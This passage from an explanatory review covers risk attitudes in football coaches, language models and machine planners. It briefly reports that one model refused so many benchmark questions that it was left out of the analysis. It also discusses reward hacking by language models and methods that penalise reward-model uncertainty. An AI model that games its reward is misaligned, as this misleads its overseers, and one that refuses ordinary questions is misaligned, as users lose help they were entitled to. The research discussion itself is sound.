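With only three possible actions, many values of τ lead to identical decisions, so the feasible set is also wide. Sandholtz and colleagues therefore report the middle of the range that fits best. Below about 0.2 and above about 0.8, changing τ barely changes the policy. A coach who always punts, for example, could have any τ below some limit. When they divided the field situations into three or more groups, each with its own τ, the estimates became badly underdetermined, so they used two groups, the team's own half and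 the opponent's half.

### How the coaches' caution varied

For comparison, Sandholtz and colleagues applied the same method to the recommendations of the 4th Down Bot, a statistical model that picks the option with the best chance of winning. Coaches were more cautious than the bot in nearly every situation. In their own half, no coach's typical τ was higher than that of a risk-neutral policy. In the opponent's half, coaches varied much more, and about half were risk seeking when their team had less than a 20% chance of winning.

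Both the coaches and the bot seemed bolder in the opponent's half than in their own, although the bot's objective is the same everywhere on the field. Some of the difference must therefore come from the method or the data rather than from a change in the coaches' attitude. One likely cause is that better teams go for it more often and also spend more time in the opponent's half, so the success rates recorded there are higher than an average team could expect.

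Coaches with less than a 20% chance of winning were much bolder in the fourth quarter than earlier in the game. In the opponent's half with a chance below 5%, they matched the bot. Coaches also became less cautious over the nine seasons, in both halves of the field and whether they were winning or losing, with the larger change in the opponent's half.

Bolder coaches did slightly better. After adjusting for team strength and field position, a 0.1 higher τ was associated with about 0.08 more points gained per fourth-down decision, but caution explained only about 5% of the variation. The model also uses league-wide odds, because the data for single teams were too sparse, so a coach who punts because his weak team would probably fail will look more cautious than he is.

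### Taste or job security

A coach may also be protecting his job. People tend to blame the players when a team punts and loses, but the coach when the team goes for it and fails. Suppose that going for it gains two points with probability 0.55 and loses two otherwise, an average of +0.2, while a punt is worth zero. A risk-averse coach with τ = 0.3 punts, because the 0.3 quantile of going for it is −2. A risk-neutral coach makes the same decision if he feels the blame for a failure as a loss of another half a point, because going for it is then worth 0.2 − 0.45 × 0.5 = −0.025 to him on average.

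Sandholtz and colleagues accept that a coach's real objective may include social conformity as well as points and wins, and they don't test whether career incentives or taste better explain coaches' choices. Some of their results are hard to explain by a fixed taste for risk alone. Coaches became bolder over nine years, so either attitudes to risk shifted across the whole league or bolder coaches replaced timid ones, if taste is the explanation. It seems at least as likely that coaches learned the odds from the statistical studies, or that going for it became normal enough to be safe for their careers. Losing teams' boldness late in the game fits a concern for blame, because a coach who is about to lose anyway has little more to fear, but it also fits simply wanting to win. The near-uniform caution in a team's own half looks like conformity, though it could partly reflect the method's inability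 to tell very cautious coaches apart.

A better test would follow the same coach before and after he signs a long contract, or compare his decisions just before and just after an owner publicly promises to keep him. On the present evidence, career incentives explain the coaches' caution at least as well as a personal dislike of risk does. A machine that learned to run a team from these records could copy caution that comes from the coaches' fear of being fired, even though it has no job to protect and the caution loses the team points.

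### Real stakes, uncertain odds

The worst loss in the Haifa experiment was 64 cents, whereas insurance customers risked hundreds of dollars and coaches risked their careers. The usual objection that people don't take laboratory gambles seriously therefore doesn't apply to the field studies. But the Haifa experimenters set the odds and paid for every point, so they knew exactly what the students faced. Researchers in the field studies had to estimate the odds from records that the decision-makers hadn't necessarily seen, and to assume that households cared about money and coaches about points. Any mistake in those assumptions changes the inferred risk aversion.

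Even when the stakes were real, the people in these studies were deciding about losses they could expect to recover from, not catastrophic ones. A household with a $500 deductible pays $500 whether the kitchen floods or the house burns down, so we can't infer from its choice of deductible how much worse a fire would be. A failed fourth down sets a football team back a few points.

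## Tests of language models on human risk attitudes

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers. Its training data describe far more human decisions, including decisions about wars and epidemics, than any record of drivers or coaches, so it might pick up human caution from them. After training, it could also learn how cautious a particular person is from a list of that person's choices in its prompt.

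### Showing a model someone's choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared making choices with writing instructions as ways for people to tell an AI agent what they want. They recruited American adults online and analysed the answers of 267. Participants first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, with the odds and some summary figures on the screen. They then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these later choices, once from the first 13 choices and once from the instructions. Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously, because one decision, made by either the participant or an agent, determined their bonus.

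Claude predicted 74% of the later choices correctly when given the earlier choices and 71% when given the instructions. With no information about the person, it still predicted 65% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

| Information about the person | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
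| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard utility model instead of Claude | 75% |

Claude correctly predicted about 8.5 of 13 answers without knowing anything about the person, 9.2 from the instructions and 9.6 from the choices. Two of the questions were easy because one lottery was clearly better, and Claude predicted 99% of those correctly from the choices. On the other 11, it was right about 70% of the time. If it also got nearly all the easy questions right without any information, it was right on only about 59% of the rest, and seeing someone's choices added roughly ten percentage points on the questions where people differ.

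The utility model in the last row is a curve with one parameter for risk aversion, plus random errors. Ellis and Huang fitted it separately to each person's first 13 choices, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from Claude's. A language model can therefore use choices about as well as a standard economic method, at least for simple lotteries. But the economic method also produces an estimate of the person's risk aversion that someone can inspect and apply elsewhere, whereas Claude only gave predictions.

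Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as the questions weren't easy. People could also have written better instructions. When Claude wrote instructions from someone's choices, a second copy of Claude used them to predict 73% of that person's later choices. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's, and the words "expected" and "value" appeared in them about seven times as often.

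### Allais-type questions

Six of the 13 questions in each round tested for violations of expected utility theory like the Allais paradox. Suppose the prizes are $30 and $40. (These amounts are only for illustration, but the odds match one set of questions.)

| Question | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $40 |
| 2 | $30 for certain | 20% chance of $40, 75% chance of $30, 5% chance of nothing |
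| 3 | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $40 |

If we set the utility of nothing to zero, someone who picks the first option in question 1 must have U(30) > 0.8 × U(40). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × U(30) > 0.2 × U(40), so they should also pick the first option in question 3. Many people switch to the second option instead, which economists call the common ratio effect. Question 2 adds a 75% chance of $30 to both options in question 3. This shouldn't change the choice, and switching between these two questions is called the common consequence effect.

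Ellis and Huang counted how often each person switched between such questions in the first round, in either direction, up to four times. A quarter of people never switched, and for them Claude was about equally accurate with the choices and with the instructions. Each switch lowered Claude's accuracy by about 4.1 percentage points with the instructions and 2.6 points with the choices. People who switched more may have more complicated preferences, which are hard to put into words, or they may have answered carelessly, since careless people also switch more often and are harder to predict.

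The difference of three points is an average, and results varied a lot from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were also poor at telling which worked better for them. Before the second round, each had to decide whether to give an agent their choices or their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Those who picked the agent with their instructions typically believed it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate.

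The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, but instructions written by GPT were no better than people's, at 71%. GPT reached 74% with the instructions that Claude had written. When the two sources of information pointed to different choices, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT followed them 49% of the time. How cautiously an agent acts for someone could therefore depend on which company trained it, even when the person provides the same information.

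### How cautious models are by default

An agent that knows little about a person has to rely on the risk attitude it acquired in training. Researchers disagree about how humanlike that attitude is.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people and six models three simulated tasks: flying a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and dividing money among investments. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. In each task, the person or model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to bold. They compared decisions made at the same danger rating, so that a model wouldn't count as more cautious merely because it rated the danger higher. This comparison only partly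 separates caution from beliefs and goals, because a danger rating can reflect both how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

The models bunched near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. Five of the six models kept the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone-piloting task but the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues suggest that training averages over the many people who give feedback, which would remove the extremes, but they didn't test this. Part of the bunching may also be due to the small number of models, since six random draws from a bell curve cover, on average, only about half the range of 100 draws.

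A model can look as cautious as people on average and still refuse different gambles from the ones they refuse. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared individual choices between gambles by 20 models and 360 people. The choices of reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were close to those that maximise the average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the payoff-maximising ones, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximise the average payoff. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, did not closely match either the payoff-maximising choices or people's choices. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose most like people, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choices and theirs.

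Ge and colleagues also compared versions of the same open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning, and this training seemed to account for most of the difference between the two groups. If so, such training could remove whatever human caution a model learned from text. All the leading models chose more like people when they saw a list of past outcomes instead of stated odds, and the conversational models changed the most. The same difference in presentation had a large effect on the students in Haifa.

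### Newer models and expected value

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found a similar shift away from caution in newer models. They tested nine models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Every question offered a sure amount or a gamble with even odds. In the simplest question, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the researchers varied the sure amount to find where the model switched between the two options. A risk-neutral model switches at about 10 tokens. In a separate comparison of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. GPT-5.6's result was as close to neutral as the test could show.

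Older models could already calculate the averages. Their written explanations suggest that they more often let details of the scenario override the numbers, whereas newer ones usually went straight to the calculation. Among GPT's replies that chose the higher average, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. (A model's written explanation isn't always the real cause of its answer.)

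Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with strong risk aversion in six of 13 realistic scenarios, including one about managing a pension fund for teachers. In that scenario, it chose a certain 6% annual return over an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. It explained that a shortfall would hurt retired people who had no way to recover, while a surplus would bring them only modest benefits. The choice could equally reflect extra aversion to risk or only a judgement about how bad the outcomes are. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5, but left it out of their main analysis because it refused to answer so many questions.

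Some models seem to have learned that people are cautious. Claude Opus 5 switched at 7.98 tokens when the tokens were for a human, compared with 9.10 when they were for itself. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 also became noticeably more cautious on a person's behalf. But four of the nine models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, made no meaningful distinction between the two cases. The models that did become more cautious were applying a general idea of what people want, since the prompt gave no information about the particular person.

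### Answers without deliberation

Results differ when models have to answer immediately. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between two investments and reply with a single letter. All twelve were risk averse. Seven were open models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, and five were commercial: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

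Their method is a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning. A language model gives every possible next word or letter a score and, at the standard setting, picks among them by exactly the exponential noise rule that IRL usually assumes for people. With open models, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly. They explained the scores by a utility of

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the average return in percent, σ is its standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. The estimates of β ranged from about 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose one investment returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%. The first has the higher utility only if β is below 4/864, or about 0.0046. A person who asked Qwen would therefore get the riskier investment, and a person who asked Ministral would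 get the safer one.

These models may look more cautious than those in the benchmark for several reasons. Most of them are older, and they had no chance to calculate. Mikaelson and colleagues likewise found that early GPT models were closer to risk neutral when they could reason before answering. The subject may matter too, because the pension fund was the only scenario in which GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk averse. Models may have learned the standard advice about prudent investing without being cautious in general.

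A single number may not describe a model's attitude well. The formula accounted for 91% of the variation in Gemma 2's scores on these investments, but *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neither expected utility nor prospect theory captured the same model's preferences among gambles with three outcomes. Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a plainly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

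### Training for good behaviour

Some of a model's caution may be a side effect of training unrelated to gambles. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) first measured the risk attitudes of 50 models with five tasks, which ranged from answering a direct question about their attitude to risk to dividing money between shares and government bonds. The models varied widely, and those that described themselves as risk averse tended to choose more cautiously.

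The researchers then fine-tuned five models, meaning that they trained them further on a small set of examples. The 178 examples demonstrated harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb. The largest changes were in Mistral 7B, an open model that had received little training of this kind:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
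| Dollars bet, out of 10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Dollars bet, out of 100 | 58.75 | 0 |
| Share of money in the stock market, from 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

In the betting task, each dollar bet had a 67% chance of being lost and a 33% chance of winning $2.50, an average gain of about 15 cents. A risk-neutral model would have bet everything. Across the five models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral), a 10% rise in scores on ethical questions went with a 2% to 8% fall in risk taking. GPT-4o, which already had high ethical scores, barely changed. The estimate depends heavily on Mistral, and running each model 500 times doesn't make up for having only five models.

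Ouyang and colleagues also told the models which attitude to adopt. The original Mistral bet $8.16 out of $10 when told to love risk and $1.78 when told to avoid it. After training on all three kinds of examples, it bet nothing in either case. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as a lasting aversion to risk, but the model may instead have become less responsive to the question. Its forecasts of companies' investment, based on their earnings calls, averaged almost exactly zero and no longer had a significant relationship with what the companies went on to invest. The version trained only to be harmless still followed instructions, betting $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it.

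These results seem to conflict with the benchmark, in which most new models were nearly risk neutral despite extensive safety training. One possible explanation is that training in mathematical reasoning has the opposite effect to safety training, and often a larger one. Neither kind of training is designed to teach a model how people weigh risks.

### Training for a particular attitude

Developers can also train a model to have a specific risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards β = 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and separately towards β = 0.0045. On investments that the model hadn't seen in training, they measured β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Training can therefore produce a chosen risk attitude quite precisely, at least for choices of the same kind, but someone has to choose the target β first.

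Liu, Yang and Tam tried to match language models' risk attitudes to descriptions of people in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025). They used 400 personas, such as a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who follows the stock market. Llama 3 8B labelled 94.5% of the women risk averse but 24.5% of the men. It also invested less in shares when playing a woman or someone over 50. But these differences almost disappeared when the researchers fitted prospect-theory curves to the model's choices between gambles and sure amounts.

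They then fine-tuned Llama 3 and a second model, OLMo 2, on pairs of statements about risk. For a persona labelled risk averse, training made a cautious statement more likely and a bolder one less likely. Fine-tuning moved the curves in the intended direction for all four types of persona they tested, but mostly by small amounts. For personas meant to avoid risk in both gains and losses, Llama's loss-aversion parameter rose from 0.32 to 0.55. Both values are below 1, which means that a loss counts for less than an equal gain. The median for the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study was 2.25.

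Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, invented the personas for this training, and a model classified them to produce the labels, so the training used no real person's choices. If the classifying model labels nearly all women as risk averse, training on those labels will teach that stereotype. A cautious man or a bold woman might then get an agent that fits them less well than it did before the training. The choices Ellis and Huang collected avoid this problem because they come from the person the agent will serve.

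### High stakes and rare losses

The experiments with people involved little money. In Ellis and Huang's study, participants earned $12 on average, including $5 for finishing, and in the Allais-type questions the worst possible result was to win nothing. Participants also read the exact odds of every lottery, so Claude didn't have to work out what they believed about the odds. The models' answers were further removed from real life, since the models received no tokens and managed no actual pension. A model that picks the safe option in a questionnaire might still take risks when it controls a real account.

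None of these studies set out to test a very small chance of a very severe loss. The nearest thing is a series of gambles in the benchmark with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, with even odds. For such a gamble, the average payoff in the worst fraction α of cases is (1.5 − 0.5/α) times the overall average, as long as α is at least 0.5. This lets us convert the approximate discount that each model applied into an α:

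| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | α at $10 | α at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0% | 8% | 1 | 0.86 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk neutral at every gamble size. The other four models became more cautious as the stakes rose, as people often do, so no single α describes any of them. They may have learned this pattern from human writing or from later training, but Mikaelson and colleagues couldn't tell which. Even the largest gamble carried no risk of losing money, since its worse outcome was a gain of $5 million.

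Bets at even odds also can't show how a model treats unlikely events. With an α of 0.68, Claude Sonnet 5 would treat a one-in-a-million disaster as if its probability were at most about 1.5 in a million, but answers to even bets can't confirm this. Mikaelson and colleagues call for tests with very low probabilities and extreme outcomes.

One study suggests that language models might handle rare events less cautiously than people do. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fits a decision-making model to several language models and to people. Gemini and one GPT model were more risk averse than people, while Claude, DeepSeek and another GPT model were strongly risk seeking. But all the language models treated unlikely events as less likely than they were, and more so than people did. If the same were true of disasters, even a model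 that looked cautious in ordinary gambles could give too little weight to a small chance of catastrophe.

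## Caution designed by hand, and whose caution to copy

Designers can make a machine cautious without observing anyone. They can build a risk measure into its objective, forbid certain actions, or have it plan for several possible goals at once and avoid anything that would be terrible under any of them. Somebody has to choose the numbers in each method, so designed caution faces the same tests as learned caution, namely whether it accounts for rare disasters and how much it hurts performance on ordinary days.

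### A fixed risk measure

The simplest approach is to minimise CVaR at a chosen level instead of the average cost, as Wu and colleagues did when they set α at 0.05 for every demonstrator. A car built this way takes road A from its first day, whoever owns it, and loses a minute each morning on average. But the car still needs a model of what can go wrong, because CVaR gives extra weight to bad outcomes in the model but can't account for a danger that the model leaves out.

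Designers must also decide whether α applies to the whole trip or to each step. Suppose a trip has two legs, and each takes 5 minutes but has an independent 10% chance of a jam, which makes it take 45. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the whole trip is 54 minutes, because most of the worst tenth of trips have only one jam. Applying the same α to each leg and adding the results gives 45 + 45 = 90 minutes, as if both legs always jammed. The gap widens as trips have more legs.

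Step-by-step caution is also hard to compute. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) presents such a planner for machines that can't observe their situation exactly. The planner estimates each CVaR from simulated futures, and the error margin in its guarantee contains a factor of 1/α for every remaining step. With five steps left, these factors multiply to 32 at α = 0.5 and 3.2 million at α = 0.05. Such bounds are usually loose, but estimates at small α do depend on the rarest samples.

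### A hard limit

A hard constraint leaves the objective alone and restricts the options:

maximise the average return, provided that the probability of a crash is at most δ.

A limit written into the software can block dangers that a risk measure would encourage. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a passenger who is very averse to being late. A car that adopts this attitude might drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit, because that gives the best chance of arriving on time. Its caution about lateness would make it reckless about safety, and a maximum speed set in the software would prevent this.

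A constraint's weakness is that it makes no trade-offs. If δ is one in a million, a machine will accept a crash risk of 0.9 in a million to save one second, even if another road is a hundred times safer, but it will refuse a risk of 1.1 in a million even on the way to a hospital. A limit per trip also doesn't limit the total. A fleet that makes a million trips a day could stay within this δ on every trip and still average a crash a day.

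### Planning for several possible goals

Suppose a self-driving car can take road A in 10 minutes or cut across a meadow in 5. The car can predict with certainty that it would cross the meadow safely and flatten the flowers, but not whether its owner would mind. The owner has never had the chance to drive there, so two reward functions fit the owner's past driving equally well. The table gives each route's travel time plus the loss of the flowers, converted into minutes.

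| What the owner cares about | Probability | Road A | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only time | 0.999 | 10 | 5 |
| Time, and very much about the meadow | 0.001 | 10 | 4,005 |
| Average | | 10 | 9 |

A car that plans for the average crosses the meadow, while one that plans for the worst reward function takes the road, however unlikely that function is. Between these extremes, the car can apply CVaR to the candidate reward functions instead of to the outcomes of a journey. The meadow's CVaR is 5 + 4/α minutes for any α of at least 0.001, so the car crosses only if its α is above 0.8.

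The probability of 0.001 has to come from a prior, an assumption the learner starts with. More records of the owner's driving on ordinary roads won't change it.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of planning to reward functions that engineers write themselves. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for those terrains without thinking of lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the written reward as evidence of what she wanted in the environments she had in mind.

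They assume that an engineer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If w is a list of weights on the terrains, the learner's belief in w is

P(w | written reward) ∝ exp(β w · φ) / Z(w) × P(w).

Here φ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows the written reward in training, and β is the degree of trust in the engineer's skill. Z(w) adjusts for how well w would score the alternatives, and P(w) is the prior. One of the paper's approximations runs ordinary IRL as if the engineer had given β demonstrations. No path in training crosses lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the fit nor the adjustment, and the robot's belief about that weight stays at the prior. The robot then samples possible weights and picks the path whose worst case across the sample is best.

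In simulations, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than the one that took its reward literally. It also did better in a harder version with no lava detector, where the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and the engineer fitted a reward to examples of the safe terrains. It struggled more when the reward relied on a classifier that forced every square, including lava, into one of the known categories. The engineers were simulated too, so the results don't show how well the assumption describes real ones.

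Worst-case planning depends on a reference point, which is easy to overlook. Adding a constant to a candidate reward function doesn't affect the choices of a planner that averages over the candidates, but it can change which candidate counts as worst. If designers fix the value of a familiar option at zero under every candidate, a worst-case planner will leave that option only for one with a higher reward under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and found that the choice made a substantial difference. The average terrain in training worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

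The method also makes a robot avoid good surprises. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expected the remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. In the meadow example, if the car spends one minute asking the owner, it can cross in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the owner doesn't mind. The average cost then falls to about 6 minutes, so even a risk-neutral car should ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the idea further, but still assumed that the learner knows which reward functions the designer could have chosen and how the robot would plan with each.

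### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offered designers a dial between the two extremes. Their learner infers a probability distribution over reward functions from demonstrations, then picks the policy that maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return under the worst fraction α of reward functions),

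with λ between 0 and 1. For the meadow at α = 0.05, the cautious part is 85 minutes, so the car crosses only if λ is above about 0.987. Because the problem is a linear program, a laptop can solve it for thousands of states in a few minutes.

Their first test used a prior and no demonstrations. A factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving an old machine alone is cheap on average, but the cost is uncertain and could be very high. With λ = 1, the planner never replaced anything. With λ = 0 and α = 0.01, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in the middle-aged ones. Intermediate settings greatly improved the worst cases while slightly lowering the average return.

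In the second test, a single demonstration on a grid stayed on white squares and avoided red ones. It didn't show how bad red was or what to do from the far corner, where the quickest way out crossed red. A planner that maximized average reward took this shortcut. A cautious planner (λ = 0, α = 0.05) also crossed one red square, because white squares might be costly too and the long way round had many of them. When Brown and colleagues measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the cautious planner avoided red completely. Because the demonstrator had visited only white squares, any reward function that made white costly would lower the demonstrator's return as well as the planner's. As in inverse reward design, the planner's caution depended on what its returns were compared with as well as on α.

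A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), replaced the linear program with trial-and-error learning and inferred the rewards from people's preferences between demonstrations.

### Ignorance that the demonstrator doesn't share

Road B and the meadow both average 9 minutes, and they have the same CVaR down to α = 0.1. Even so, measuring the owner's α on road B does not justify using it for the meadow. The owner's caution on road B concerns an uncertain event, a jam. The owner knows what the meadow is worth and so never faces the car's gamble, which means the owner's driving cannot reveal an attitude to that gamble.

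A risk-neutral owner might risk traffic jams and still be horrified to find the meadow destroyed. If the car copied that owner's α of 1, it would cross the meadow. A car that copied a very cautious owner's α of 0.05 would avoid the meadow, but also many harmless things that the owner had never done. Brown and colleagues distinguish their method from those that try to match the demonstrator's sensitivity to risk, and they see no obvious way to adapt those methods.

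Designers could still choose to use a single α everywhere, on the grounds that a ruined meadow is equally bad whether chance or ignorance caused it, but driving data can't support that choice. Chance and ignorance also differ in practice. The car can ask about the meadow, but nobody can tell it whether tomorrow's traffic will jam. Delays from jams average out over a year of commuting, while a mistaken belief about what the owner wants leads to the same error until somebody notices. More relevant human evidence would come from people acting for someone whose wishes they don't know, such as a relative making a medical decision.

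A machine can also be uncertain about how the world works. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to a learner's uncertainty about the transition probabilities. In its analysis, the effect of that uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so the extra caution fades with experience. Repeated drives to work don't reduce the car's caution about the meadow in this way.

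### Pessimism about learned rewards

Most recent work on planning under uncertain rewards concerns language models. Developers commonly train them with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's ratings to score answers. A language model can learn to produce answers that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual precaution, called pessimism, is to lower the score wherever the reward model is unsure. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists ways to measure that uncertainty, including training several reward models and checking how much they disagree.

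Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the main rules for combining such scores are versions of one formula:

effective reward = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ],

where r is the uncertain reward and β is a positive number. A very large β gives the plain average and a very small β gives the worst case. In between, the formula is roughly the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. For the meadow, it gives a cost of 9.9 minutes at β = 10,000, 57 minutes at β = 1,000 and about 3,300 minutes at β = 100. The car crosses only at the first setting.

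Pessimism about uncertain rewards often works in tests. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each score before choosing the best of several answers, and the designers set the multiple. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain scores less influence during training and reports less reward hacking and better answers on three datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards both when the model is unsure and when people's preferences are uncertain, which cut reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds by 93.6%.

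All of these methods depend on the machine detecting when it is uncertain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with a well-built set of n reward models, the loss from reward hacking shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But developers often build all the models from the same base model, so the models tend to make the same mistakes. If every reward model fails to account for the meadow, they will all rate crossing as acceptable, and there will be no uncertainty to penalise. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that conservative training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when a model later learns from new experience, although developers had assumed it would make that stage safer.

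A machine can be cautious about outcomes but optimistic about values. The algorithm in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) scores each plan by its CVaR at a fixed α. Among the reward functions that fit people's feedback so far, it uses the one under which its best plan scores highest. It then carries out that plan and asks for feedback on the result. This optimism helps the algorithm learn what people want and is useful as long as mistakes do little harm, but it would make the car cross the meadow before finding out what people want.

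### A prior about danger, updated on videos

Designers can also combine general knowledge of danger with demonstrations. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot arm that moves household objects. ChatGPT listed 338 kinds of object and rated about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe together) to 5 (safe). A vision model matches objects in the camera image to the list. The ratings supply a prior that, for example, a cup of water near a laptop is dangerous, even if nobody has demonstrated it.

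The demonstrations were seven short videos of a person moving one object safely around another. From these, a small network learned how close people bring different objects. The robot multiplies the two parts:

viability = (share of safe demonstrations closer than d) × (prior probability that the pair is safe),

where d is the distance between the objects. Suppose the prior for a cup and a laptop is 0.25 and the designers require a viability of at least 0.1. The robot must then keep the distance within which 40% of the safe observations fell. If ChatGPT's rating halved the prior, the robot would need the distance that covers 80% of them. (This leaves out an adjustment that weakens the prior as distance grows. Without it, a prior of zero would mean that no distance was safe.)

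The method needs no examples of spills or injuries, which is an advantage when the dangers are rare. It can do without such examples because it assumes that only people's tasks and their wish to be safe make the distance between objects depend on what the objects are.

In one test, 17 people ranked videos of a cup moving through two scenes. The system agreed with them about the safest and riskiest routes in both scenes, while GPT and Gemini models often disagreed. The comparison was uneven because the language models saw only the first and last frame of each video, while the system saw 20 frames. In a second test, 14 people rated how risky the arm's movements were in 16 tasks. They gave the best rating to the system's movements 134 times out of 224, to movements a person steered by remote control 62 times, and to either of two robot policies trained on demonstrations at most 14 times each.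 Raters may want more caution than a human operator shows, or the remote control may have been awkward to use.

The mixed design covers many more dangers than seven videos could, but it doesn't measure anyone's risk aversion. As with the driver's choice of road, a wide gap between a cup and a laptop could reflect beliefs, the severity of possible harm, or caution. Chen and colleagues say the absolute values have no physical meaning and serve only to rank situations. The designers chose the threshold of 0.1, which turns the ranking into a hard buffer around each object.

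### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two models for setting the risk attitudes of AI agents that act with little supervision. A proxy represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, developers set the available attitudes and users choose from a small menu, as they do with retirement funds. One such menu, from the broker Charles Schwab, had no option to hold only shares. In a simulation from 1970 to 2014, its conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and its aggressive portfolio returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%.

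The case for proxies starts from autonomy. If your financial adviser secretly bets your retirement savings on something very risky and wins, you end up richer. But the adviser has still wronged you if you care about what risks people take with your life, and not only about money. A machine that overrides its user's caution for the user's own good is paternalistic in the same way.

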